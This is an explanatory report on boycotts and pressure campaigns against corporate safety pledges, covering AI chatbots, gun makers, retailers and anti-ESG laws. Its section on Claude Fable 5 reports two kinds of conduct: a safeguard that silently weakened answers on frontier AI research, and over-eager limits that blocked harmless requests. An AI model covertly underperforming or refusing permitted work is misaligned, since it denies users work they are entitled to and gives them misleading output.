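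OpenAI did make a concession on style, though it was not a promise to stop switching models on users. In mid-October, when Altman promised to treat adults like adults, he also announced a version of ChatGPT whose personality could be closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. The campaign had kept the model available for roughly six more months. Wu collected 61,846 posts under the hashtag from August to the end of March and found that their demands went well beyond access to GPT-4o, to how companies should manage changes to their models. OpenAI did not bring the model back again. The notice may have helped the company, because a sudden removal gave people the strongest grounds to complain about lost choice. Lai found that such complaints tended to appear alongside the language of rights.

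### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Developers won a faster concession from Anthropic. On 9 June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that weakened answers, without telling users, when it detected requests about building the most advanced AI models. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document that describes its safety testing. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that an outcry began within hours and that by the next day Anthropic had promised to make the limits visible. A spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff".

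Anthropic had estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but because they were hidden, a developer who received a poor answer couldn't tell whether a limit had caused it. A hidden limit gives every developer a reason to distrust the product, while a visible one inconveniences only those it blocks. Fable 5's restrictions on biology and cybersecurity showed a notice and passed the request to a weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called Fable 5's safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", but the uproar was about the hidden limits.

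Some critics objected to the limit itself as well as its secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging everyone else's. If so, the limit would concentrate power in one company without slowing progress at the frontier. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the suspicion that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly. Anthropic defended the safeguard as a way to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms. That defence addresses the charge of bad motives, but Howard's point about concentrated power holds even if the motives were good.

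In response to critics, Anthropic stopped keeping the limits secret but did not weaken them. The programmer Willison (2026) welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusal entirely.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

The largest customer campaign pushed for stricter limits, though it didn't begin over safety. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that activists started QuitGPT after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC. The organisers also objected that the US immigration agency ICE was screening job applicants' CVs with a tool built on GPT-4. Qubit's *Politikai okokból hirdettek bojkottot a ChatGPT ellen az USA-ban* (2026), a Hungarian article based on MIT Technology Review's reporting, says the organisers included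 democracy activists, climate experts and technology workers. They were inspired by a video in which the marketing professor Scott Galloway argued that mass cancellations could eventually move the stock market, which big companies care about more than principles.

OpenAI's Pentagon agreement of 28 February brought the boycott a safety demand and a much larger audience. QuitGPT accused the company of putting profit before public safety by agreeing to "any lawful purpose". According to Open Magazine's *'QuitGPT'*, protesters wanted a public, legally binding commitment not to take part in mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose information, the organisers also demand that OpenAI's executives stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's super PACs.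 They would end the boycott only after verifying that OpenAI had met all these demands, so adopting the safety limits alone would not be enough.

The organisers thought ChatGPT was vulnerable because switching is easy. They said in a statement quoted by Common Dreams that its users "skew young and progressive" and that many don't know about the alternatives. *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) lists the replacements they recommended, including Claude, Google's Gemini and several smaller services. The advice about Gemini soon looked doubtful, because in April Google reportedly gave the Pentagon more control than OpenAI had.

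About three dozen people attended the protest outside OpenAI's offices on 3 March. Some talked about surveillance and weapons, while others had come because of billionaires, data centres' use of water, or human extinction. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* doubts that they formed a coalition. Most of those interviewed used AI regularly, and several were already loyal to Claude. Their reasons for leaving OpenAI were so varied that the company would have to do very different things to win them back.

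### How many people left?

QuitGPT claimed 700,000 pledges in mid-February, according to Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT*. It claimed 1.5 million participants by 2 March, 2.5 million soon after and four million by June. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the campaign as saying it counts website signatures, social media shares and "credible app usage data". The total can include people who never paid for ChatGPT and can count one person twice.

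Independent figures come mainly from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose almost 300% on 28 February from the previous day. QuitGPT's organisers claim a rise of almost 600%, about twice Sensor Tower's figure. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and its daily US downloads passed ChatGPT's for the first time. A second firm, Appfigures, also found this, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash*.

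| Measure | Change | Who produced the figure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who "took action" | 700,000 rising to 4 million | QuitGPT | Mid-February to June 2026 |
| Cancelled ChatGPT subscriptions | Over 200,000 | QuitGPT's estimate, unverified | Not stated |
| US uninstalls of ChatGPT | Three times the previous month's daily average | Sensor Tower | 28 February to 3 March |
| US daily users of ChatGPT | Down 13%, then 5% | Sensor Tower | 28 February and 1 March |
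| US downloads of Claude | Up 37%, then 51% | Sensor Tower | 27 and 28 February |
| Subscription revenue in the Claude app | Up 28%, then 25% | Sensor Tower | 27 and 28 February |

These daily changes were less dramatic than they look. The drop in ChatGPT's users came on a weekend, and its US daily users were only 2% lower than the week before. By Monday 2 March, its daily users worldwide were rising again. Claude grew from a small base, and ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large.

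Claude's rise began before OpenAI's deal, so the deal can't explain all of it. Claude ranked 124th in Apple's store in late January and had climbed most of the way to the top by 22 February, before the talks with the Pentagon collapsed. Its downloads jumped on 27 February, the day before OpenAI announced its agreement. Those first new customers were probably either joining a buycott in support of Anthropic's refusal or reacting to the publicity. Anthropic had also recently released a feature that lets new users import the memories another chatbot has stored about them.

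Even QuitGPT's own numbers are small compared with ChatGPT's total use. FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* gives ChatGPT more than 900 million weekly users, so four million participants would be less than 0.5%. If 200,000 people cancelled a $20 monthly plan, OpenAI lost about $48 million a year, or about 0.2% of its annualised revenue, which Platformer put at $25 billion at the end of February. The organisers also claim to have cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but OpenAI had no listed shares whose price could fall.

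The effect on downloads and uninstalls is documented only for the first few days. Sensor Tower's figures stop on 3 March, when uninstalls were still rising and Claude was still in first place, and they don't show how many people later reinstalled ChatGPT. QuitGPT kept recruiting, but in June Tom's Guide wrote that ChatGPT was still enormously popular and that the campaign was unlikely to slow AI adoption by itself.

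### What OpenAI changed in its agreement

OpenAI revised its Pentagon agreement on 2 March, two days after the surge in uninstalls began. It added the sentence against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and the language on purchased data. Platformer reported later that week that the company was negotiating again for further safeguards because the earlier effort had failed to reassure the public. The changes moved towards QuitGPT's demand on surveillance, but they left in place the permission for all lawful purposes, which the campaign had objected to most.

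Embarrassment explains such a quick response better than lost revenue does. A subscriber who cancels a monthly plan has usually paid for the rest of the month, so OpenAI would have lost little money by 2 March. Some of the embarrassment came from inside the company, where many employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal. Fortune (2026) described Altman's public defence of the deal as aimed partly at them. In his leaked post, Amodei also wrote that OpenAI had cared about "placating employees", but he was a rival and later apologised for the tone, so his opinion adds only a little support.

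Even QuitGPT's organisers give employees some of the credit. They also say Altman admitted at a staff meeting that he had handled the deal badly. The boycott probably helped by turning a dispute over contract wording into front-page news. But employees, lawyers and journalists were criticising the same wording at the same time, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed.

### Organised campaigns and scattered complaints

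The protest against Fable 5's hidden limits was the least organised of these, but it got the quickest result. There was no petition, and the critics didn't agree on what they wanted. But they included prominent researchers, former Anthropic employees and safety experts who usually took the company's side. Anthropic recruits from these people and needs them to believe its safety claims. QuitGPT had an organisation, a list of demands and, by its own count, millions of participants, yet OpenAI never accepted its terms.

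The size of the concession also mattered. Anthropic had to show a notice, and OpenAI had to keep an old model running and add clauses to a contract. Neither company had to give up a product or a major customer. If OpenAI had made a binding refusal of military work, it would probably have lost the Pentagon agreement.

Ordinary complaints about refusals have no organisers and no single demand, but they may still influence companies, which can adjust a classifier without announcing a change of policy. Anthropic said in June that it was working to reduce Fable 5's false positives as fast as possible. But it had expected to block some harmless requests at first, so it might have made the same adjustments without complaints.

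General dislike of AI has had less visible effect. In April, Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* observed that growing scepticism didn't seem to be changing what AI executives said in public. One student quoted there felt she had to learn to use AI to compete for jobs, even where it conflicted with her ethics. Such pressure is an obstacle to the public boycott of all generative AI that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for that September. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) argues that the leading companies admit to creating grave dangers and have no serious plan for reducing them. Fewer people will agree to give up generative AI, as Marcus asks, than to switch chatbots, as QuitGPT asked, but their money wouldn't go to a rival AI company.

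### Why business customers count for more

One business contract can bring in as much revenue as thousands of individual subscribers, who each pay $240 a year on a $20 monthly plan. At the University of Edinburgh, according to QuitGPT's organisers, a supporter gathered 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth more than a million dollars a year. If the university agreed, the company would lose as much revenue as it would from losing over 4,000 of these subscribers. Anthropic is especially exposed to such decisions because it has more than 300,000 business customers, according to Bloomberg News' *Anthropic Sues Pentagon Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

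Businesses find it harder than consumers to leave an AI company. To switch, a company that has built its software around Claude has to rewrite instructions, test another model's answers, repeat security checks and perhaps wait for a contract to expire. This makes businesses less likely to leave in sudden anger, but those that do leave are unlikely to return soon. It also makes businesses care a great deal about whether a supplier will change the product without warning.

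Some businesses objected to stricter safeguards in June 2026. Anthropic keeps every prompt and answer from Fable 5 and related models for 30 days to look for misuse. It can keep flagged material for up to two years, according to CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure*. The rule applies on every platform that offers the models, including those of cloud providers. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the requirement. Law firms and hospitals have similar reasons to worry because they hold confidential information.

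Anthropic kept the data retention rule, which still applied when access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026). Anthropic could fix the flaw in its limits on AI research by displaying a notice, but it couldn't stop storing the data without defeating the purpose of the retention rule. Customers had to accept the rule to use the most capable model, or use an older one.

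Commercial rivalry explains much of the other anger among Anthropic's partners that month. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, which relays reporting from The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*, describes partners who were surprised mostly by a new product rather than by safeguards. Anthropic had invited the design companies Figma and Canva to be partners in launching Claude Design, then added so many features that it competed with them. Figma withdrew. Developers also feared that Anthropic might restrict its models further to protect its own apps. Customers find it harder to trust a safeguard that limits what they can build when it comes from a company that sells competing software.

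Demand nevertheless stayed strong. The Information reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown fivefold in five months, to nearly $50 billion. The new app users from the spring can't account for much of that growth, and the figure is too early to reflect June's complaints. But a company growing so fast can annoy some of its customers without much harm to its business, at least while they lack a better alternative.

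Defence contractors had less choice than any other business customers, because they had to follow the Pentagon's ban in their military work. A contractor in that position leaves to protect its Pentagon business, whatever it thinks of Claude's caution, so its departure is not evidence of what it wants from an AI model. In its lawsuit, Anthropic said the government's actions could jeopardise hundreds of millions of dollars in the near term. That is several times what OpenAI would have lost in a year if every cancellation QuitGPT claims were real.

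## What happened when customers boycotted earlier corporate safety pledges?

The download figures for the ChatGPT boycott cover only a few days, but sales records for some older boycotts cover years. In 2000, American gun owners boycotted the gun maker Smith & Wesson because it had promised the government safer guns and stricter controls on sales. The company's sales fell by more than a third within a year, and its next owner didn't consider itself bound by the promises. Dick's Sporting Goods, which restricted gun sales in 2018, also lost business but kept its policy and later grew.

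### The agreement Smith & Wesson signed

By early 2000, about 30 American cities and counties were suing gun manufacturers over the costs of gun violence. President Clinton had said his administration could support another suit on behalf of public housing authorities. On 17 March, Smith & Wesson agreed to change how it made and sold guns. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2000) listed the other signatories as the Treasury, the attorneys general of New York and Connecticut, and 11 cities and counties, which pledged to drop any suits against the company. Smith & Wesson promised more than the law required, but did so to escape lawsuits. The agreement was also firmer than most AI companies' pledges, because the parties intended it to bind them as a contract and a court order.

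Some terms concerned the guns themselves. According to HUD's *Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of the Treasury*, the company would supply external locks within 60 days and internal locks within two years. Within a year, it would make its handguns so that a child under six could not easily operate them. It would also spend 2% of its firearms revenue on "smart guns", which only an authorised user can fire.

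Other terms concerned dealers. Smith & Wesson would supply only those who accepted a code of conduct, which required them to:

- sell at a gun show only if every seller there ran background checks
- sell only to people who had passed a safety course or exam
- hand over one handgun on the day of a multiple purchase and the rest after 14 days
- stop selling semiautomatic assault weapons and large magazines
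- carry at least $1 million in liability insurance, where available

The White House's *Clinton Administration Reaches Historic Agreement with Smith and Wesson* (2000) adds that the company would act against dealers who sold disproportionate numbers of guns later used in crimes. HUD estimated that 1.2% of dealers sold 57% of such guns, so the focus on dealers made sense. But while Smith & Wesson could redesign a revolver by itself, it needed independent shops to cooperate with the dealer code, and they could sell other brands instead.

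### How gun owners and dealers organised

The National Rifle Association (NRA) attacked the agreement within three days. *The Smith & Wesson Sellout* (2000), published by its lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, argued that the agreement would impose on the whole industry policies that Congress and state legislatures had rejected. Hegseth later objected to Anthropic's limits on similar grounds. The argument had some force in the gun case, because buyers and dealers had no say in a settlement that would have changed how they bought and sold guns. The NRA also claimed that exempting police and military guns from the design rules proved the rules weren't about safety. This claim was weaker, because an agency had to certify that it needed the exemption.

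Other gun-rights supporters called for a boycott. Joseph Olson, a law professor at Hamline University, sent an e-mail in late March urging people to stop buying the company's guns, knives and hats through 2001. If everyone did, he wrote, "there would be no S&W to keep the 'deal'". The lobby group Gun Owners of America also backed the boycott.

Dealers and wholesalers also had commercial reasons to refuse, since the code would have cost them money and selling the brand could offend their customers. Reason's *Gun Dealers* (2000), an opinion column that welcomed the boycott, reported that many retailers preferred to stop selling Smith & Wesson's guns. RSR Group, a wholesaler and Smith & Wesson's biggest customer, said the company had "agreed to something we can't adhere to".

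Officials responded with a buycott. The day after the signing, HUD (2000) announced that it would direct 3,200 public housing authorities to prefer guns from companies that adopted the new code. According to Hausman, writing in the trade press, 28 cities and counties agreed to give similar preferences. But police forces bought too few guns to make up for the loss of many consumers. Smith & Wesson's annual report, *Form 10-KSB* (2002), shows that law enforcement bought about 15% of its handguns and American consumers about 65%. The police share was probably lower before the boycott drove consumers away.

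The attorneys general of New York and Connecticut, who had signed the agreement, suspected an illegal conspiracy and joined four others in an antitrust investigation of the gun industry. The Federal Trade Commission opened its own inquiry in August 2000 and closed it three years later, according to Sturm, Ruger's *Federal Trade Commission Closes File* (2003). IndustryWeek's *U.S. Regulators Call Off Antitrust Probe Of Gun Industry* (2005) reports that the commission found too little evidence that gun companies had colluded. Some rival gun makers sued, claiming that the government's buying preferences restrained trade.

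Smith & Wesson began to retreat about a month after signing. In a "clarification" on its website, it said that the gun-show rule did not cover private sales, the only sales that federal law did not already subject to background checks. The company also limited the rule on multiple purchases to its own guns, so a customer could leave a shop with any number of pistols from other makers. The Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group, called the settlement a sham in *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* and pointed out that the company had already been supplying trigger locks with all its handguns.

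The company issued the clarification before it admitted to losing any business. Its president, Ed Shultz, said in *Gun Industry Punishment Probe Grows*, a news report from that spring, that sales had not declined and that he knew of only two dealers who had left. He had good reason to sound calm, but if he was telling the truth, the threat of lost sales was enough to make the company soften its promises.

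### How much did the boycott cost?

Smith & Wesson suspended most of its manufacturing in July. In October it replaced Shultz and announced about 125 layoffs, or 15% of its workforce. The company blamed both slumping sales and the boycott, according to Deseret News' *Smith & Wesson to idle 125, cites slump, boycott* (2000).

Smith & Wesson's net sales fell 37%, from $112.0 million in the year to April 2000 to $70.7 million the following year, according to the audited accounts Saf-T-Hammer (2001) filed after buying the company. But a company spokesman said the boycott had cut sales roughly in half, according to HeraldNet's *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet* (2001). He may have meant only handguns, since the accounts also include handcuffs and metalwork for other manufacturers.

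The boycott can't explain the whole fall, because Smith & Wesson's sales had dropped by about a quarter from their 1995 peak of $150 million before the boycott could have had much effect. ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry* reported in May 2001 that handgun sales had also dropped nationwide, perhaps because falling crime had made fewer people want a gun for protection.

Smith & Wesson also faced growing foreign competition. The Department of Labor found in *Certification Regarding Eligibility To Apply for Worker Adjustment Assistance* (2000) that handgun imports had risen by more than 78% in the first nine months of 2000 and had "contributed importantly" to the company's decline. That finding entitled laid-off workers to federal help, but it did not require imports to be the main cause. The boycott could also have increased imports, because a gun owner who refused to buy a Smith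 & Wesson might buy an Austrian Glock instead. But the company's largest customer had already switched some of its purchases to imports in 1999, before the agreement that prompted the boycott.

Sales abroad offer a rough comparison, since few foreign buyers had any reason to join an American boycott.

| Market | Year to April 2000 | Year to April 2001 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $95.5 million | $55.6 million | −42% |
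| Europe | $7.9 million | $5.7 million | −28% |
| Asia | $5.2 million | $3.4 million | −34% |
| Latin America | $2.9 million | $4.8 million | +66% |
| Elsewhere | $0.5 million | $1.2 million | +167% |

Sales in Europe and Asia together fell 30%, which suggests that the company had serious problems unrelated to American gun politics. If its American sales would have fallen 30% anyway, about $11 million of the domestic loss would be due to causes specific to the United States. If they would have fallen only 8%, as foreign sales did overall, that amount would be about $32 million. Either amount would still include the effects of imports and a weak home market. The boycott therefore probably cost the company between several million dollars and $30 million in its first year, but the foreign markets were too small and erratic for a more precise estimate.

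A single customer accounted for more than a quarter of the company's total decline in sales. According to the accounts, that customer's share of net sales fell from 17% to 11%, or from about $19 million to $8 million. The customer was probably RSR, a wholesaler that had publicly refused the code, though RSR had already been shifting towards imports, which may explain some of the drop.

### The sale and the end of the agreement

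Smith & Wesson's British owner, Tomkins, bought the gun maker for more than $100 million in 1987. In May 2001 it sold the company for $15 million to Saf-T-Hammer, a small Arizona maker of gun locks, which also took over a $30 million debt to Tomkins. The Los Angeles Times' *Start-Up Acquires Smith & Wesson* (2001) attributed the low price to the boycott and to lawsuits that could still have left a buyer owing enormous damages. The lawsuits help explain the price, but they gave customers little reason to stop buying the company's guns.

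The boycott didn't cause Tomkins to sell Smith & Wesson. In January 2000, two months before the agreement, The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (2000) relayed a British report that Tomkins was putting the company up for sale, perhaps for more than $160 million. Tomkins wanted to concentrate on engineering, and Smith & Wesson was the last business left to sell in a division it was closing, according to The Auto Channel's copy of the sale announcement (2001). A seller in that position might accept a low offer, so the gap between $160 million and the final price doesn't measure the boycott's effect.

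The agreement faded away without anyone formally repealing it. The NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, later added a note to its *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000) saying that the Bush administration, which took office in January 2001, had abandoned the agreement. By 2002 Smith & Wesson believed the agreement was not legally binding and had informal confirmation that HUD would not enforce it. The company still warned investors that a court might disagree, and that compliance would hurt its sales because no competitor had to follow the same rules.

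Smith & Wesson had also received little in return for signing. HUD claimed in *Cuomo and Street Announce Philadelphia Joins Communities Dropping Lawsuits Against Smith & Wesson* (June 2000) that 17 local governments had dropped their suits. But the company reported in 2002 that nine of the original signatories had sued it and none had permanently dismissed its case under the agreement. HUD may have been counting promises to drop suits. Boston, which was not an original signatory, did reach a settlement in court, but the two sides later rescinded it and the judge dismissed the city's claims.

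Some safety work continued under the new owner, which planned to fit its trigger lock to Smith & Wesson guns for about $12 each. Smith & Wesson was still developing a smart gun in 2002, mostly with federal grants. Neither project imposed requirements on dealers or limited what customers could buy. The company repaired relations with its distributors, and RSR was again its largest distributor in 2002. Sales recovered only to $76.5 million in the year to April 2002, a figure the company later restated, and were still about a third lower than before the boycott.

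The agreement might not have survived even without the boycott, because a new president did not want to enforce it. The boycott's larger effect may have been on other gun makers. Quartz reports that none followed Smith & Wesson's example, and some of the most ambitious terms depended on others joining. For instance, unless the top eight manufacturers agreed, the company would not have had to put smart-gun technology in all new firearms.

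### Dick's Sporting Goods kept its policy

On 28 February 2018, two weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, Dick's Sporting Goods announced that it would stop selling assault-style rifles and large magazines, and would no longer sell any gun to customers under 21. Its chief executive, Ed Stack, had already removed the rifles from the main Dick's stores after the Sandy Hook school shooting of 2012, so the end of assault-style rifle sales mainly affected the company's 35 Field & Stream outdoor stores.

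Gun owners called for a boycott. The gun industry's trade association expelled Dick's, and gun makers including Springfield Armory and Mossberg stopped supplying it. Stack, the chief executive, later estimated that the policy had cost the company about $150 million in sales in 2018, a little under 2% of its revenue. In an October 2019 television interview, he put the cost at about $250 million. Both estimates may include some sales that Dick's would have lost anyway, because demand for guns was weak across the country in 2018.

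Sales at established stores fell about 3% in the 2018 financial year but rose nearly 4% in 2019. Total revenue rose from $8.4 billion in 2018 to $8.8 billion in 2019 and $12.3 billion in 2021. The pandemic, which increased demand for exercise and outdoor equipment, explains much of the later growth. The results show that the company could afford the gun policy, though not that the policy helped business.

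Dick's was in a much safer position than Smith & Wesson. It could replace guns with other products. It removed hunting goods from ten weak stores as a trial, and when sales there improved, it did the same in 125 more. It applied the rules in its own stores, so it didn't have to persuade independent dealers to adopt them. Stack controlled a majority of the shareholder votes, which made it hard for investors to remove him while sales were falling.

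### What researchers have measured

The sociologist Brayden King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) examined boycotts of American companies from 1990 to 2005 that national newspapers had reported. Companies were more likely to make at least a partial concession when press coverage was heavy and when their sales or reputation had already been declining. Coverage also had a stronger effect on companies whose reputation had recently suffered.

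King estimated that roughly a quarter of nationally reported boycotts succeed, and in related work he found that share prices fell by nearly 1% for each day of national coverage. He argues that boycotts seldom reduce revenue much, and that executives give in mainly to protect the company's image. Smith & Wesson fits his account quite well, since its sales had been falling for years and it softened its promises within weeks. But newspapers may give more coverage to boycotts that already look likely to succeed, which would make coverage seem more effective than it is. King's sample also leaves out boycotts without national newspaper coverage, most of which probably failed.

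Online anger can be a poor guide to sales. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, which makes beans and other foods popular with Latino families, praised President Trump at the White House. Calls for a boycott dominated social media, and Trump's supporters responded by buying Goya in support. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (2023), by Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu, used purchase data from a panel of American households and found that Goya's sales rose by 22%, then returned to normal within three weeks. Sales rose by about 56% in heavily Republican counties, with no comparable drop in heavily Democratic counties or among Latino customers. Regular customers liked the brand and kept buying it, and people who had bought it to make a political point had little reason to do so again.

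Bud Light did much worse. In April 2023 the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney promoted the beer in a short video, and conservatives began a boycott. The same three researchers found that household purchases over the next three months were about 28% lower than in the same period of earlier years. The drop lasted through the rest of 2023. The brand's owner, Anheuser-Busch InBev, reported that its US revenue fell 10.5% in the second quarter, mainly because of Bud Light. The company tried to calm the boycotters by saying it had never intended to be part of a divisive discussion. The statement did not bring them back, and it angered some gay and transgender customers, who felt the company had abandoned Mulvaney.

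In September 2019, 145 chief executives signed a letter urging the Senate to expand background checks on gun sales. The letter is a closer parallel than Bud Light's advertisement or the Goya case, neither of which involved a safety pledge. *The Effects of CEO Activism* (2023), by Young Hou and Christopher Poliquin, used mobile phone location data to compare visits to the signatories' stores before and after the letter. Visits fell in more conservative areas relative to more liberal ones, but the difference was modest and faded over the following weeks. The letter did not change what people could buy in those stores, so customers who disagreed with it had no continuing reason to stay away.

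### Why some losses last

A boycott lasts longer when people give up little by joining it. Bud Light drinkers could buy Coors Light or Miller Lite from the same shelf at about the same price, and few could have told the beers apart in a blind tasting. Smith & Wesson's customers could choose Glock, Ruger, Beretta or several other brands. A family that has cooked with Goya products for years gives up more by switching.

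A boycott's effect also depends on what share of the company's own customers are angry. Nearly all of Smith & Wesson's American consumers were gun owners, whom the new rules would affect. Bud Light sold to drinkers across the political spectrum, but many were conservative. At Dick's, people who bought shoes and footballs far outnumbered those who wanted an assault-style rifle. A company that relies on a national poll can therefore misjudge the reaction, because a promise that most of the public supports may still offend most of its buyers.

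People stick to a boycott more faithfully when others can see what they buy. Someone who orders a Bud Light in a bar or takes a Smith & Wesson to a shooting range may have to explain the choice to friends, while nobody sees a can of beans in a kitchen cupboard. Using a product in public can also keep the boycott going after the news coverage ends, because each joke about the brand reminds people of it.

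Shops and wholesalers can turn a temporary loss of customers into a lasting one. When a wholesaler like RSR stops ordering a brand, even customers who don't care about the boycott have trouble finding it. A struggling beer can also become harder to find when a supermarket gives some of its shelf space to rivals. A company may then need to win back a few buyers for large chains before it can win back the public. Dick's suffered less when other companies refused to deal with it because it owned its stores, and the gun makers that cut it off were withholding products it was already selling less of.

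## How did climate, diversity and content-moderation pledges come under attack?

Gun owners and beer drinkers pressured companies mainly by refusing to buy their products. The campaigns against corporate pledges on climate, diversity and online content relied more on public contracts, antitrust suits and federal investigations. These campaigns did the most damage to pledges that companies had made together. An advertisers' alliance closed in August 2024 and the largest climate alliance for banks closed in October 2025, both before any court had found that their members broke the law.

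### Texas and the "boycotters" of fossil fuels

ESG stands for environmental, social and governance criteria, which some investors and companies use alongside financial ones. By 2021 most large American banks had adopted ESG policies of some kind, and several limited their business with fossil-fuel companies or gun sellers. Texas, a major oil and gas producer, was the first state to pass laws against such banks. *Gas, Guns, and Governments* (Garrett and Ivanov, 2023) reports that some legislators described the idea behind the laws as "boycott Texas, and we'll boycott you".

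The main Texas law, SB 13, took effect in September 2021. It requires state pension funds to sell most holdings in any financial company that the comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, lists as boycotting energy companies. Firms with ten or more employees must also promise not to boycott energy companies to win public contracts worth more than $100,000. A companion law, SB 19, bars banks that limit their business with the gun industry from public contracts. Citigroup and others had adopted such limits after the Parkland shooting.

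Five large underwriters left the Texas market when the laws took effect: JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Fidelity Capital Markets. Underwriters buy new bonds from towns, school districts and other public bodies and resell them to investors, and these five had handled about 35% of the state's municipal borrowing. Garrett and Ivanov could measure the effect of their departure because public bodies tend to stay with the same underwriters. The school district of Pflugerville, near Austin, had raised about 70% of its money through the five, while the district of Mesquite, near Dallas, had never used them. The researchers compared borrowers like these before and after September 2021.

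Interest rates rose by up to 0.41 percentage points for borrowers that had raised most of their money through the departing banks. Garrett and Ivanov estimate that Texas borrowers will pay an extra $300 million to $500 million in interest on the $31.8 billion they borrowed in the first eight months. They estimate that the banks, which the laws were meant to punish, gave up between $54 million and $95 million, which is no more than a third of what the public lost.

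The estimate is fairly convincing. The pattern held when the researchers added borrowers in other states that used the same banks, and they found no effect on bond auctions when they tested a false start date of 2019 for the laws. But the estimate measures the combined effect of the two laws, and the extra cost may not have lasted. In May 2022 JPMorgan told Texas that it did not boycott energy companies, and it soon resumed underwriting bonds there, as did Citigroup and Fidelity.

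*Texas Anti-ESG Laws Are Working* (2024), a response to a later cost study, relays the states' argument that these laws protect their oil and gas industries. If the laws brought more capital to those industries, Texans got some benefit in return for the extra interest. Garrett and Ivanov knew of no such benefit but could not rule it out.

By the end of 2022, 17 states had proposed or passed similar laws, but they did not act together. West Virginia banned five financial firms that July for their policies on coal. Texas published its own list a month later, and BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, was the only firm on both lists. A shared list would have threatened banks with far greater losses, because Texas makes up only about a tenth of the national municipal bond market.

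SB 13 has since been in and out of force. In *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar* (February 2026), Judge Alan Albright of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas held that it violated the First Amendment. The law's definition of a boycott includes "any action" intended to penalise a fossil-fuel company, which could cover a speech or a climate march. Albright also found the law too vague. It exempts decisions made for an "ordinary business purpose", yet the comptroller had listed companies that gave ordinary business reasons, without explaining why he didn't believe them. He had also said publicly that companies could get off the list by leaving associations that promote sustainable investing.

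On 29 May the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit suspended Albright's order during the state's appeal (*American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar*, 2026). The Bond Buyer's *Texas again enforcing law targeting fossil fuel boycotters* reports that Texas resumed enforcement. Judge James Ho wrote separately that SB 13 is "about spending, not speech", and compared it to the civil rights laws that deny public money to institutions that discriminate. His argument is strong when a state objects to how a fund invests, but weaker when the state objects to which associations a company belongs to, since a membership is not an investment.

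### How joint climate pledges became evidence of collusion

Banks and asset managers had made many of their climate pledges through alliances. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance promised to cut the emissions from their loans and investments to net zero by 2050. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative asked the same of investment firms, and investors in Climate Action 100+ pressed the largest polluters to cut emissions. Pledging together made each bank's pledge more useful, because a coal company that loses one lender can easily borrow from another unless most lenders have made the same promise.

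Republican officials argued that the climate alliances were acting as cartels. In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general demanded documents from six big American banks about their role in the banking alliance. The following May, 23 attorneys general wrote to members of a similar alliance of insurers, and several of the largest members left within weeks. In Congress, Jim Jordan's House Judiciary Committee demanded records from climate groups and investors, and in June 2024 its staff published a report accusing a "climate cartel" of collusion.

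In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three of the largest asset managers. The states claimed that the three had used their combined shareholdings in coal companies to make the companies cut production, which raised prices. Cutting production can increase a coal company's profits, so the states could present a climate policy as a scheme that benefited the companies' shareholders. The case cites climate initiatives as "substantial evidence of a horizontal agreement", according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*.

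In August 2025 a federal judge in Texas let most of the case go ahead. He cited the firms' public climate commitments, their votes against coal company directors, and their joining a climate initiative at around the same time. He also counted their "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" as a sign of an agreement. At that stage he had to decide only whether the accusations were plausible, and he did not find that anyone had colluded. But any company in a climate alliance now had reason to think its membership could count against it in court.

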